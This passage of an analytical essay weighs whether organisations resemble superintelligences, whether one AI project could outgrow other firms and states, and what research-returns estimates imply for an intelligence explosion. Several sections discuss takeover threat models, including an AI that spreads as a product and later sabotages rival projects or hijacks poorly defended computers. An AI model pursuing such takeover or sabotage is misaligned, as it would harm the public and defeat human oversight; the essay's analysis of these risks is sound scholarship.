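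The remaining differences come mostly from the points where people have to decide. Suppose a system does a hundred steps of a project at one minute each, and a manager then takes two days to approve the result. The project takes two days, one hour and forty minutes, and an infinitely fast system would shorten it by about 3 per cent. Human decisions also limit throughput. If the system produces a thousand designs a day and the engineers can check fifty, the company gets fifty checked designs a day, however capable the system becomes.

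Catalini and colleagues build their economic model on this problem. The cost of getting a machine to do a task keeps falling, while the cost of checking the work falls much more slowly because it depends on human time. They conclude that people's capacity to check, rather than intelligence, will limit growth. They also expect companies to skip the checks, because a company that does so keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. If they are right, competition will remove this difference between organisations and machines in many industries before the machines are reliable enough to go unchecked. States may keep their checks for longer, since they often create delays on purpose, for example by having appeal courts review earlier decisions.

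OpenAI has already had to wait for people in this way. On 9 September 2026, its models produced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. According to the company's announcement, quoted in Peter Woit's blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), it finished a machine-checkable version on 16 October. It then gave the 1,147 pages to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before they released it. The committee still had the proof in November, when Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) described the arrangement.

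Machine checking can reduce the need for human judgement, which weakens Miles's caveat about recognition. In the programming language Lean, a computer can check every step of a proof, so people can accept a proof that none of them could have recognised as correct by reading it. They still have to check that it proves the right thing. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, but by a different argument.

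Most organisations have nothing like the proof checker Lean for their own decisions. No program can certify that a merger will work or that a treaty will keep the peace. On such questions, an organisation that insists on understanding a plan before acting is still limited to plans its leaders can understand.

### Ideas that no human had found

If a superintelligence had ideas of an entirely new kind, a company that only recombined its employees' ideas would fall short of it. Mathematical results from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether AI has such ideas yet. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said the model that produced the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture "did not invent something fundamentally new". Scientific American attributed a later result, on a question about groups called the soficity problem, to superhuman patience in putting pieces together. The main step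 combined ideas from two papers, one from 2016 and one from 2019.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture looks more original. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even rough solutions to certain systems of equations. Earlier attempts were held back by the limitations of two known codes (ways of writing information with built-in redundancy), and the model invented a new code that avoids them. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson (2026) reports that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, spent weeks working out how the proof works, with help from another OpenAI model and from colleagues including Subhash Khot, who first proposed the conjecture. So people could understand the idea once they had it, though experts had worked on the problem for years without finding it.

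The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November with the company's model Claude. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*) that at first glance the proof used "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's proof of a weaker version. It will take time to find out whether any of these ingredients are new to mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge decided not to publish. He doesn't yet understand all of the arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

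On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of the hypothesis. He took a completely different approach and used no AI. According to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, his former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad, considered the proof credible and without major gaps. If Masullo can finish it, then one person working alone could solve the most famous problem in mathematics. He had worked on it for almost twelve years, while Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks.

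## Do organisations make themselves more intelligent, and why has this not run away?

Organisations make themselves better at solving problems, and some of their improvements make later ones easier. The process has not run away because each round of improvement has tended to take more human effort than the last, and organisations can't create more people, so they have to compete with each other to hire them.

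Sebastian Benthall's post on the LessWrong forum, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, applied the argument for an intelligence explosion to existing organisations. He accepted that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to become more intelligent, and that this could be disastrous if its motives are unlike ours. But he thought many organisations already fit this description. Economists routinely model them as having preferences, they can be far better than any individual at achieving their goals, and they spend money on analysts, software and AI research to improve. He counted an organisation's computers as part of it. Despite his title, he was worried, but more about existing organisations than about a future machine.

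### Does versatility matter?

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had told Benthall that organisations lack human versatility. They may be better than people at digging oil wells, but they aren't usually the best at proving theorems or composing novels. They also consist of people, whose skulls limit the size of their brains, while an AI's hardware could fill a warehouse.

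Benthall answered that we should judge an intelligence only by the skills its goals require, so an oil company is no less intelligent for being unable to write a novel. Many organisations also already have a warehouse full of computers.

The point about computers is good, but the point about goals is too broad, because a thermostat also has every skill that its goal requires. A better answer came up later in the discussion. An organisation that suddenly needed an excellent flute player would hire one, while no individual can acquire a skill that quickly.

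The argument for an explosion doesn't require complete versatility. Chalmers restated it without the word "intelligence", and his version requires only an ability that helps to create more of the same ability. How much each improvement helps with the next therefore matters more than whether a company can write novels.

### Hiring, procedures and computers

Hiring is the quickest way for an organisation to improve, but it mostly moves ability from one place to another. If a bank hires the ten best statisticians in a city, the other employers there lose them. Good statisticians are better than others at recognising talent in their field, so each one hired helps the bank choose the next, but this feedback loop ends once the bank has hired the best ones available. A larger staff can also divide the work more finely. Yudkowsky lists professional specialisation, along with science, among the discoveries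 that changed the pace of human progress.

Better procedures can also help more directly with their own improvement. One example from the discussion of Benthall's post was an issue tracker, the shared list in which a software company records faults and unfinished tasks. If programmers improve the tracker, they can fix faults faster, including faults in the tracker. This is recursive self-improvement on a small scale, but the gains soon run out. If programmers spend a tenth of their time keeping track of tasks, even a perfect tracker can raise their productivity by at most about 11 per cent.

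An organisation can also buy computing power to supplement its human brains. Computing power keeps getting better, but competitors can usually buy the same machines.

### Engelbart's laboratory

The American engineer Douglas Engelbart built a laboratory around using better tools to make better tools. His daughter, Christina Engelbart, explains in *A Lifetime Pursuit*, a short history of his work, that he wanted organisations to get better both at their main work and at improving themselves. He thought both depended on much the same abilities, so money spent on them should earn compound returns. He called this strategy bootstrapping.

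Engelbart set out the plan in a 1962 report, and from 1963 the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, helped fund his laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute. The staff used their own system for everything, and it linked their program code, design documents, bug reports and customer records. In 1968 he demonstrated it to more than a thousand computer professionals, who saw a computer mouse, linked documents and on-screen video conferencing.

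Robin Hanson later asked what chance an observer should have given this group of pulling far ahead of the rest of the world. Engelbart never suggested that it would, but he seemed to have everything such a plan needed. He had understood very early what computers could do, and his team improved the tools it used to make its tools. Yet the laboratory never had more than 47 people. In 1977 the institute sold the commercial rights to the system to Tymshare, which put the team to work on commercial products and cut the research on how organisations improve.

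Yudkowsky's explanation, in the debate volume by Hanson and colleagues, is that the tools did not help with the hardest part of the work. A writer who overestimates how much effort goes into struggling with the typewriter may expect a word processor to save 20 per cent of the work and find that it saves 2 per cent. The rest of the effort goes into thinking of good sentences and arguments, which happens in the brain. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (2002) quotes Engelbart's hope that researchers did not "have to wait until we learn how the mental processes work". He was right that they could build useful tools without this knowledge, but the tools left the mental processes largely unchanged.

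The laboratory also depended on progress made elsewhere. In Yudkowsky's example, a group that creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses will advance 0.5 per cent faster if it becomes 50 per cent more productive. He also imagined a 50 per cent boost that leads to a 10 per cent boost and then a 1 per cent boost. Multiplied together, these make the group 67 per cent more productive, which is far too little to overtake a world with a thousand times as many brains.

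Hanson found it hard to believe that modern tools had made office workers only 10 per cent more productive than in 1950. Yudkowsky replied that even a large gain matters little here if it happens once and doesn't help to produce the next. Yudkowsky's percentages are invented, and no one can confirm them from the history, because the laboratory's new owner ended the experiment before anyone could see where the returns would level off.

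### Designing chips with chips

One of Hanson's readers argued that Engelbart's plan had more or less succeeded, but across the whole computer industry rather than in his laboratory. Engineers now need powerful processors to arrange the billions of transistors on the next generation of processors.

In a guest post on Charles Stross's blog, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that Intel was already a superhuman intelligence that used tens of thousands of people and a vast number of processors to design better processors and better software for designing them. This helped to sustain Moore's law, but the doubling time stayed roughly constant. Intel's growth was exponential at best, whereas hyperbolic growth would have required the doubling time to keep shrinking.

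Even this steady pace required a growing number of people. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) divides chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. By this measure, doubling the density of chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. On average, each doubling needed about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before.

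Whether the loop runs away depends on how much extra effort each doubling brings in:

| Extra research effort after each doubling | Time between doublings |
|---|---|
| None | Grows from 2 years to 36 |
| 14 per cent | Stays at 2 years |
| 30 per cent | Shrinks by 12 per cent each time |

In the last case, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 17 years. This calculation assumes that twice as many engineers take half as long, which is optimistic. The industry stayed close to the middle row. Its designers had better computers every year, but each doubling still needed more researchers than the one before. The companies kept up by selling more chips and hiring more engineers.

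But growth continued despite the rising difficulty. In the comments on Benthall's post, Gwern pointed out that diminishing returns mean only that the next unit of input produces less than the last. Humanity achieved the most in the same centuries in which returns diminished. Computing, for example, did not decline after 1950 just because machines once used to calculate hydrogen bombs came to be used for students' homework.

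The result also depends on how progress is measured. Bloom and colleagues count every doubling of transistor density as the same amount of progress. A researcher in 2014 added thousands of times as many transistors to each square millimetre as one in 1971, so counting transistors instead would show researchers becoming more productive. But doublings are the right measure here, because the question is why growth kept a constant doubling time instead of speeding up. Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern in the American economy as a whole, where research effort has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a steady rate.

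### Why size helps cities more than companies

Hiring more people also increases the time spent on coordination. Suppose everyone in a company must spend 15 minutes a week with each colleague. In a team of ten, this takes a little over two hours of each person's week. In a company of 161 people, it takes the entire 40-hour week, leaving no time for work. The total amount of work is greatest with about 80 people, who spend half their time talking to each other.

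Real companies avoid this through hierarchy, in which most people talk mainly to their managers and a few colleagues. But hierarchies lose information. In *The UFAI among us* ("UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI"), another LessWrong post, Phil Goetz described corporations as AIs with human components. He thought they were good at passing information down and poor at passing it up. If each of six layers of managers passed on nine-tenths of what mattered, just over half would reach the person at the top.

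The physicists Geoffrey West and Luís Bettencourt studied data on more than 23,000 publicly traded companies and found that profit per employee falls as companies grow, which West blamed on bureaucracy. In cities, they found that wages and output per person rise with population. Both patterns fit the formula Y = aNᵝ, where Y is output or profit, N is the number of people and a is a constant. Output or profit per person rises with size if β is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. At 1.15, roughly what they found for cities, a city ten times as large produces 41 per cent more per person. If β were 0.9 for companies, a company ten times as large would make 21 per cent less profit per employee.

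Gwern cited this research against Benthall, as evidence that organisations are very different from a future AI. The research is good evidence that companies don't grow without limit, but profit per employee is a poor measure of intelligence. A company that takes its best opportunities first will earn less per employee as it expands, even if its staff solve problems as well as before. Cities may also look better than they are, because able people move to them. One of Benthall's readers added that a growing city needs more food and more roads from outside, which the figures leave out.

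Cities also last longer than companies. West noted that New Orleans survived Hurricane Katrina and Hiroshima survived an atomic bomb, while Pan Am and Enron are gone. He put the average company's lifespan at 40 to 50 years. When a company dies, its staff scatter, and much of what they knew about working together is lost. Less is lost if another company buys it, and Stross thought such acquisitions were the usual reason for short corporate lives.

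No city has run away from the others either, despite the advantages of size. In a parody of the intelligence explosion, Hanson imagined that clever people discover a deep theory of cities. They use it to build a city so attractive that everyone moves there, and spend the profits on an even better theory. He thought this wouldn't happen because cities work well mainly by getting many details right, and nobody understands how all the details fit together. Chief executives have the same difficulty when they reorganise a large company, because they can't foresee everything the change will disrupt.

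### Poor copies

Natural selection improves things without understanding them, so it might seem a way round this difficulty. Companies compete, some of them fail, and some set up new companies. But Yudkowsky, in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), argued that this produces very little cumulative improvement. He relied on an equation from evolutionary biology:

change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

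Relative fitness here means the number of successors a company leaves divided by the average, and the covariance measures how strongly fitness is associated with the characteristic. Suppose half of all companies keep careful records and leave an average of 1.2 successors each, while the others leave 0.8. The covariance is then 0.1, so if every successor copies its parent exactly, the share of companies that keep careful records rises from 50 to 60 per cent in one generation. It passes 98 per cent after ten.

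Now suppose half of the successors ignore their parents' example and are careful or careless at random. The share reaches only 55 per cent after one generation and never gets past about 59 per cent.

Copying DNA introduces about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so small advantages can build up over millions of generations. Companies have had far fewer generations, and much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, who can't be copied into a subsidiary. Yudkowsky concluded that human designers produce the complicated features of companies, while bankruptcy removes some of the failures. He compared this to stars, since we are more likely to see long-lived ones even though they don't pass their longevity on to new stars.

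One reader objected that a successful idea can spread from company to company by imitation. This doesn't require new companies to form or old ones to go bankrupt, but it can be very slow. Another reader pointed out that the engineer W. Edwards Deming and others promoted statistical quality control to American manufacturers from the 1930s to the mid-1980s, but few adopted it. When imitation does work, it also removes the first company's lead, so growth is spread across companies instead of concentrated in one.

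### Ten years to a cycle

Readers of Goetz's post disagreed about whether any of this counts as recursive. One said that corporations can't improve themselves explosively. Another replied that corporations change how they work and sometimes change how they make those changes. This second reader thought that a present-day corporation sent back to the 1950s, with modern methods but only the technology of that time, would soon outmanoeuvre its competitors, and that the same would be true of any fifty-year gap back to the Middle Ages. The reader considered a ten-year cycle fast.

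The definition of recursive self-improvement sets no minimum speed, so a ten-year cycle can qualify. But the thought experiment shows only that companies have accumulated good methods, many of them invented elsewhere, not that they have become faster at inventing new ones. Short corporate lives also limit how much ten-year cycles can compound. A company that lasts 45 years has time for four cycles, and if each makes it 20 per cent more capable, it will end up only about twice as capable as it began.

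Another contributor to Benthall's thread argued that if organisations could easily have become far more powerful, the ambitious ones would have done so already. A sudden change would therefore need a new cause. The contributor thought that becoming completely digital might be one, but that organisations still had people in them.

### When the parts are no longer human

Organisations have long been able to change what their members know and how they look for new knowledge, but not their members' brains. Yudkowsky considered this limit the most important one, and because of it he rejected the idea that humanity is already in an intelligence explosion. Farming supported more inventors but did not rewrite their neural circuitry, whereas an AI that designed a better way to store memories could use it to store its own. An organisation that does its thinking with AI can get much the same effect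 by replacing an old model with a better one, so AI affects this limit more directly than any other.

It can also add researchers without waiting for universities to train them. In the chip example, this could move an industry from the middle row of the table to the bottom one, if each improvement in chips paid for enough additional AI researchers. The supply of researchers would then be limited by computers and electricity rather than by the number of talented people willing to change jobs.

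Copying should become much more reliable too. Carl Shulman considered emulations, which are digital copies of human brains. An owner could test one version thoroughly and then make copies that begin with the same loyalties. The copies could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before they diverged. An organisation staffed in this way could give a subsidiary the same managers as its parent, which human chief executives can't do. But exact copies would not evolve by themselves, because selection requires variation, so someone would still have to supply new designs.

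Coordination overhead would probably fall, but not to zero. A contributor to Benthall's thread described databases in which the total communication between n machines grows as n log n. Going from a thousand machines to a million therefore only doubles the communication per machine, whereas a meeting of a million people is impossible. Communication grows this slowly only for tasks that divide into fairly independent pieces.

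Research would keep getting harder even if machines did it, because the difficulty comes from the problems, not the researchers. If the next doubling in chip density takes 14 per cent more effort, machines will have to make that extra effort too, unless they find a better approach. Some problems also get much harder as they grow. With known methods, finding the shortest route for a travelling salesman can take about twice as long for each extra city, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more city in the same time. Organisations usually avoid this by accepting a route that is good enough.

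An organisation would still depend on suppliers and the physical world. Yudkowsky noted that Engelbart could not have improved the chips or the electricity he bought, because other companies produced them. A chipmaker with unlimited AI engineers would be in a better position, but it would still have to send each design to a factory and wait for the chips before it could test them.

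## Could one AI project outgrow every other firm and state?

One AI project could outgrow its competitors if its software kept speeding up its own improvement and few of the project's discoveries leaked out. Recent estimates put this feedback loop close to the point where progress starts to accelerate, but the margins of error are wide enough that it could fall on either side. Outgrowing states is harder, because better software doesn't by itself bring tax revenue, territory or an army.

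### Leaks and recursion

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this question on a blog in late 2008, and their posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI's very rapid self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a clearer title for one of Hanson's posts, and that phrase describes their disagreement well.

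Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that would use its tools to improve its tools and keep its main improvements secret until its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Groups of tools sometimes improve each other quickly, he wrote, but such bursts usually run out, and no more than three in human history have substantially changed the world's economic growth. Most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users. A company that shut itself off would have to find all of them itself. He thought Engelbart's laboratory had the big insights but lacked the small ones.

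Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It narrows when companies buy parts from each other, since the winner's suppliers gain too, and when information leaks. Shared standards make leaks more useful, because competitors can fit what they learn into their own products. Hanson believed that the gap had narrowed over time. One form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less unequal results, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more.

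Yudkowsky accepted all these conditions and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. He thought recursivity and the accumulated advantage from earlier wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Unlike a firm, which can't redesign its employees' brains, an AI that rewrites its own thinking produces its own most important input.

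He gave other reasons why rivals might not keep up. Competitors with very different designs share fewer standards, so each can make less use of what leaks from the others. Many people can use a good design at once, but an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers could keep other AIs off them. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure what "recursivity" meant and didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

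Whether one project could outgrow the rest depends largely on how much of its own progress it produces. Suppose that each new version of a system takes a year of work, half by the project and half by its suppliers. If the project becomes ten times as fast and its suppliers don't speed up, the next version still takes almost seven months. If the project does 99 per cent of the work itself, the next version takes less than six weeks. Yudkowsky's argument needs a figure near 99 per cent. That is conceivable for a system's software, but no AI company produces close to that share of its own chips and electricity. The leading companies also build their models on broadly similar designs, so Hanson's point about shared standards seems to hold for now.

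### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom reduced the question to an equation. *Superintelligence 6*, from the online reading group on his book, gives it as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people or machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to make smarter. Depending on how the two develop, the takeoff could be slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) or fast (minutes to days).

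Bostrom used the equation to argue that a project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world even if others had more research capability in total, because much of that capability isn't directed at the project's system. The essayist Brian Tomasik quotes this reason in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world has 1,000 units of research capability but uses only 5 of them to improve one AI, which contributes 1 unit itself. Once the AI reaches 5 units, it contributes as much to its own improvement as the people working on it. Beyond that point it contributes more than they do, although the world is still 200 times as capable. If recalcitrance stays constant, so that each unit of effort adds one unit of capability a year, the AI reaches 5 units in about six months and passes the world's 1,000 units after about five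 years.

The result depends almost entirely on recalcitrance. If the AI becomes harder to improve in direct proportion to its intelligence, it still ends up doing most of the work of improving itself within a year and a half, but it needs about 970 years to reach 1,000 units. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the world does not change and that no rival has a similar system. One reader in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion accepted that effort would increase once people became very interested in a project, but pointed out that effort on all kinds of projects increases all the time without any of them coming to rival the rest of the world.

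Tomasik replied that people outside a project contribute to it even when they aren't trying to. About 15 people built IBM's Watson, the computer that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in roughly four years, but they used tools that millions of others had developed. Watson was also a far smaller advance than a system that could take over the world would be. Tomasik thought the number of people needed for such a leap was a main point of disagreement between those who expect a fast takeoff and those who expect a slow one.

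Bostrom also suggested that several windfalls might suddenly lower recalcitrance or raise effort once a machine reached human level. For example, the machine might read the whole internet or attract a lot of money for hardware. Tomasik objected that people would have collected these windfalls earlier, with weaker systems. Before developers built a machine that reads like a ten-year-old, they would have built one that reads like a six-year-old and given it the internet.

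He was right on both counts. Companies trained language models on a large part of the internet long before the models could do a researcher's job. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier AI companies are already investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

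Tomasik conceded more on speed and copying, which he considered perhaps the strongest arguments for a takeoff that looks rapid to human observers. A human-level AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person might do the work of 10,000 engineers. He expected there to be more than 10,000 AI developers by then, but with enough hardware the AI could copy itself until it outworked them all. He thought this gain might happen only once, and that any rich and technically advanced group not far behind could do the same. Even a single gain, though, could radically change the balance of power between people and machines. This argument gives more reason to expect machines in general to outpace people than to expect one project to outpace the others.

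### Taking over or trading

The engineer and writer J. Storrs Hall argued that to turn itself into a world power, an AI would have to outpace the whole world economy, with its billions of people, natural resources and machinery. He thought it would do much better to specialise and sell its services, as most people who want power or wealth do. Tomasik found this argument one of the more convincing.

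The arithmetic supports Hall. A company with sales of $100 billion a year would have to double them ten times to reach about $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy. Long before then, it would run out of customers with money to spend, unless its products also made those customers much richer, in which case the growth would no longer be confined to one company.

But trade doesn't rule out domination. Tomasik suggested that an AI could spread by becoming a useful product that many people want to install, and later use its position to sabotage competing projects or break into important systems. He found this more plausible than very rapid self-improvement, and thought even a human-level AI might manage it. Hall gives a good reason to expect an ambitious AI to begin by trading, but that trade could put it inside the firms and governments it would later have to overcome.

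### Acceleration on fixed hardware

The 2008 debate had almost no measurements to draw on. Since 2025, economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate whether AI could speed up its own progress through software alone, with no new chips. A software-only explosion is the kind that could most easily happen inside one company.

The central quantity is the returns to research, *r*. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a note for the research group Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) define it as the number of times output doubles when the total research to date doubles. For software, the output is efficiency, or how much work a given set of chips can do.

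Suppose a company's chips run 1,000 AI researchers, who do as much research in a year as people had done on the problem before. If *r* is 1, the software is now twice as efficient, and the same chips run 2,000 researchers. To double the total again, they have to do twice as much research as last year, which takes them another year. If *r* is 1.2, the chips run about 2,300 researchers, who finish in ten and a half months, and each later doubling is quicker still. If *r* is 0.8, the chips run only about 1,740, who need almost fourteen months, and progress slows down. (For simplicity, the example adds the new researchers at the end of each round, whereas they would really arrive throughout.)

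The value of *r* also determines how much a head start helps. The table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, that *r* stays constant, and that twice as many researchers do twice as much. It also assumes that a rival with the same chips follows the same path six months later, and that nothing leaks between the two.

| *r* | Time to a thousandfold gain in efficiency | Leader's efficiency compared with the rival's at that point |
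|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.3 years | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 5 years | 2 times |
| 1.07 | 4.1 years | 2.8 times |
| 1.2 | 3.1 years | 6 times |
| 1.9 | 1.7 years | 90 times |

Below 1, the rival gradually catches up. At exactly 1, the leader stays twice as efficient forever. Above 1, the same six-month lead becomes more and more valuable. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives this widening gap as a reason to expect that the winner would take everything.

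Leaks greatly reduce the leader's advantage, as Hanson would expect. If the rival learns enough from the leader to cut its delay to three months, the advantage falls from 6 times to 2.6 times when *r* is 1.2, and from 90 times to 27 times when *r* is 1.9. The rival can also buy more hardware. With six times as many chips, it could run as many researchers as a leader whose software was six times as efficient.

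The estimates of *r* mostly lie between 0.8 and 2. Davidson and colleagues cite past figures of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under fixed limits) and about 1.4 for image recognition, with an outlier of 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. Chan and colleagues use central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9, drawn from three fields of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

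These models assume that many weak researchers can substitute for a few strong ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The tasks that still need people limit progress if only efficiency improves. Improving only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks without adding researchers. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both.

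Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate ranges from 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and describe past AI development. Better measurements of how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the result, more than better measurements of everything else combined.

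Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues concluded in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) that the self-improvement loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They roughly calculated that each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, while the actual figure was about 9 per cent and rising. They also pointed out that AI might improve quickly at making AI more efficient without improving as fast at the broader work the economy needs. A project could then get far ahead of every other AI laboratory without outgrowing large companies in other industries, such as oil.

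Davidson and colleagues also considered loops that include hardware. They put the odds of accelerating progress at about 50 per cent for software alone, 65 per cent for chip design alone and 80 per cent for chip production alone, where robots build the factories. These figures leave out regulation and other human obstacles. The software loop needs only one company and the computers it already has. Chip design currently involves Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and the machine maker ASML, among others, and production also needs mines and power stations. A single project would therefore find it hardest to control alone the loops that are most likely to accelerate.

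### Are there enough computers for the experiments?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests take a lot of computing power. If a company had a million automated researchers but only enough computers to run a hundred large experiments, most of the researchers might contribute very little.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers can make up for scarce computing power. They used estimates of staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the companies' mix of people and computers changed as relative prices changed. The result is expressed as an elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is above 1, researchers can replace much of the missing computing power, for instance by designing experiments more carefully, but if it is 0,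 extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had shifted their spending towards it, as they would if computing could replace labour. But the largest models had also grown, so a full-scale test needed far more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many near-full-scale experiments a company could afford, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A software explosion is plausible under the first way of counting but implausible under the second.

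The 27 observations from four companies are too few to settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because they had a figure only for OpenAI in 2024. Chan and colleagues think the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests. If AI got steadily better at such predictions, the same computers would support a growing number of useful experiments, and the shortage would matter less. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the experts' disagreement mainly to a lack of strong evidence.

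Training time also limits growth. Ord stresses that the steps have to keep getting shorter for growth to head towards infinity, and training a leading model can take three months or more. At four generations a year, each new system would have to be 5.6 times as good as the last to produce a thousandfold gain in twelve months. Companies could shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much they can gain that way.

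Ord also notes that if only efficiency grows, the result is a "labour explosion", with more workers but not smarter ones. He treats this as roughly a lower bound, since the AI could also work on its own intelligence. The difference matters for firms and states because a government can hire or rent more workers, and many copies of one system tend to have the same ideas, but it would be much harder to compete with a rival whose ideas were better than anyone else's.

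### The American nuclear monopoly

Bostrom calls a lead that ends the competition a decisive strategic advantage. A forum article, *Decisive strategic advantage*, defines it as superiority sufficient for complete world domination. It adds that domination may be much harder than threatening destruction, because the leader may also have to be safe from every existing or future attack.

An AI project with a large lead in software would begin with few of the powers of a state. States can tax whole populations, control their territory, and make laws and enforce them with police and soldiers. A superintelligence could help its owner acquire some of these powers, but at different speeds. Chan and colleagues identify cyberspace as an area where a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Technologies that need physical experiments and new supply chains would take longer, even if the system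 designed them quickly.

The best-known case of a sudden lead in power is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Tomasik notes that the United States did not use those years to destroy the Soviet Union, and that a country with the only superintelligence might also hold back. But American leaders also had practical reasons not to attack, since they had few bombs at first and destroying cities would not have given them control of such a large country. They also failed to keep the bomb's design secret. Spies passed it to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb followed it closely.

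Some of this would apply to a superintelligence. Its owner might choose not to use it for conquest, its designs could leak, and factories would still take time to build. Several states now have nuclear weapons, so an AI project trying to dominate them would have to disable those weapons or persuade the states not to use them. Chan and colleagues warn that rivals who expected to fall hopelessly behind might strike first, or threaten to.

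In other respects a bomb is a poor comparison. It can't design a better bomb, so the American lead didn't compound. Tomasik thought that AI would allow far more sophisticated surveillance and control than anyone had in the 1940s, so the owner of a monopoly on superintelligence might preserve it without attacking anybody, or might outcompete the rest of the world economically. The Soviet Union took four years to catch up, which would be a long time in a software race. With *r* at 1.9, the leader in the table gains a thousandfold in less than two years.

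### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In 2026 the US government showed that it could act quickly against an AI company. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of one of them, Claude Fable 5.

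Later that month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small number of government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that it did so under pressure from the administration. Neither company had needed a licence to release a model, and officially neither needs one now. In August the administration reportedly finalised a framework for advanced models but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

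Observers disagreed about the motive for the action against Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes it to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials weren't very worried about the model and were continuing a feud over Anthropic's limits on military use. If Transformer is right, the case is even stronger evidence of state power, because the government could remove a leading company's best products for weeks without a pressing reason. The government could do this because Anthropic complied and has staff, offices and customers under American law.

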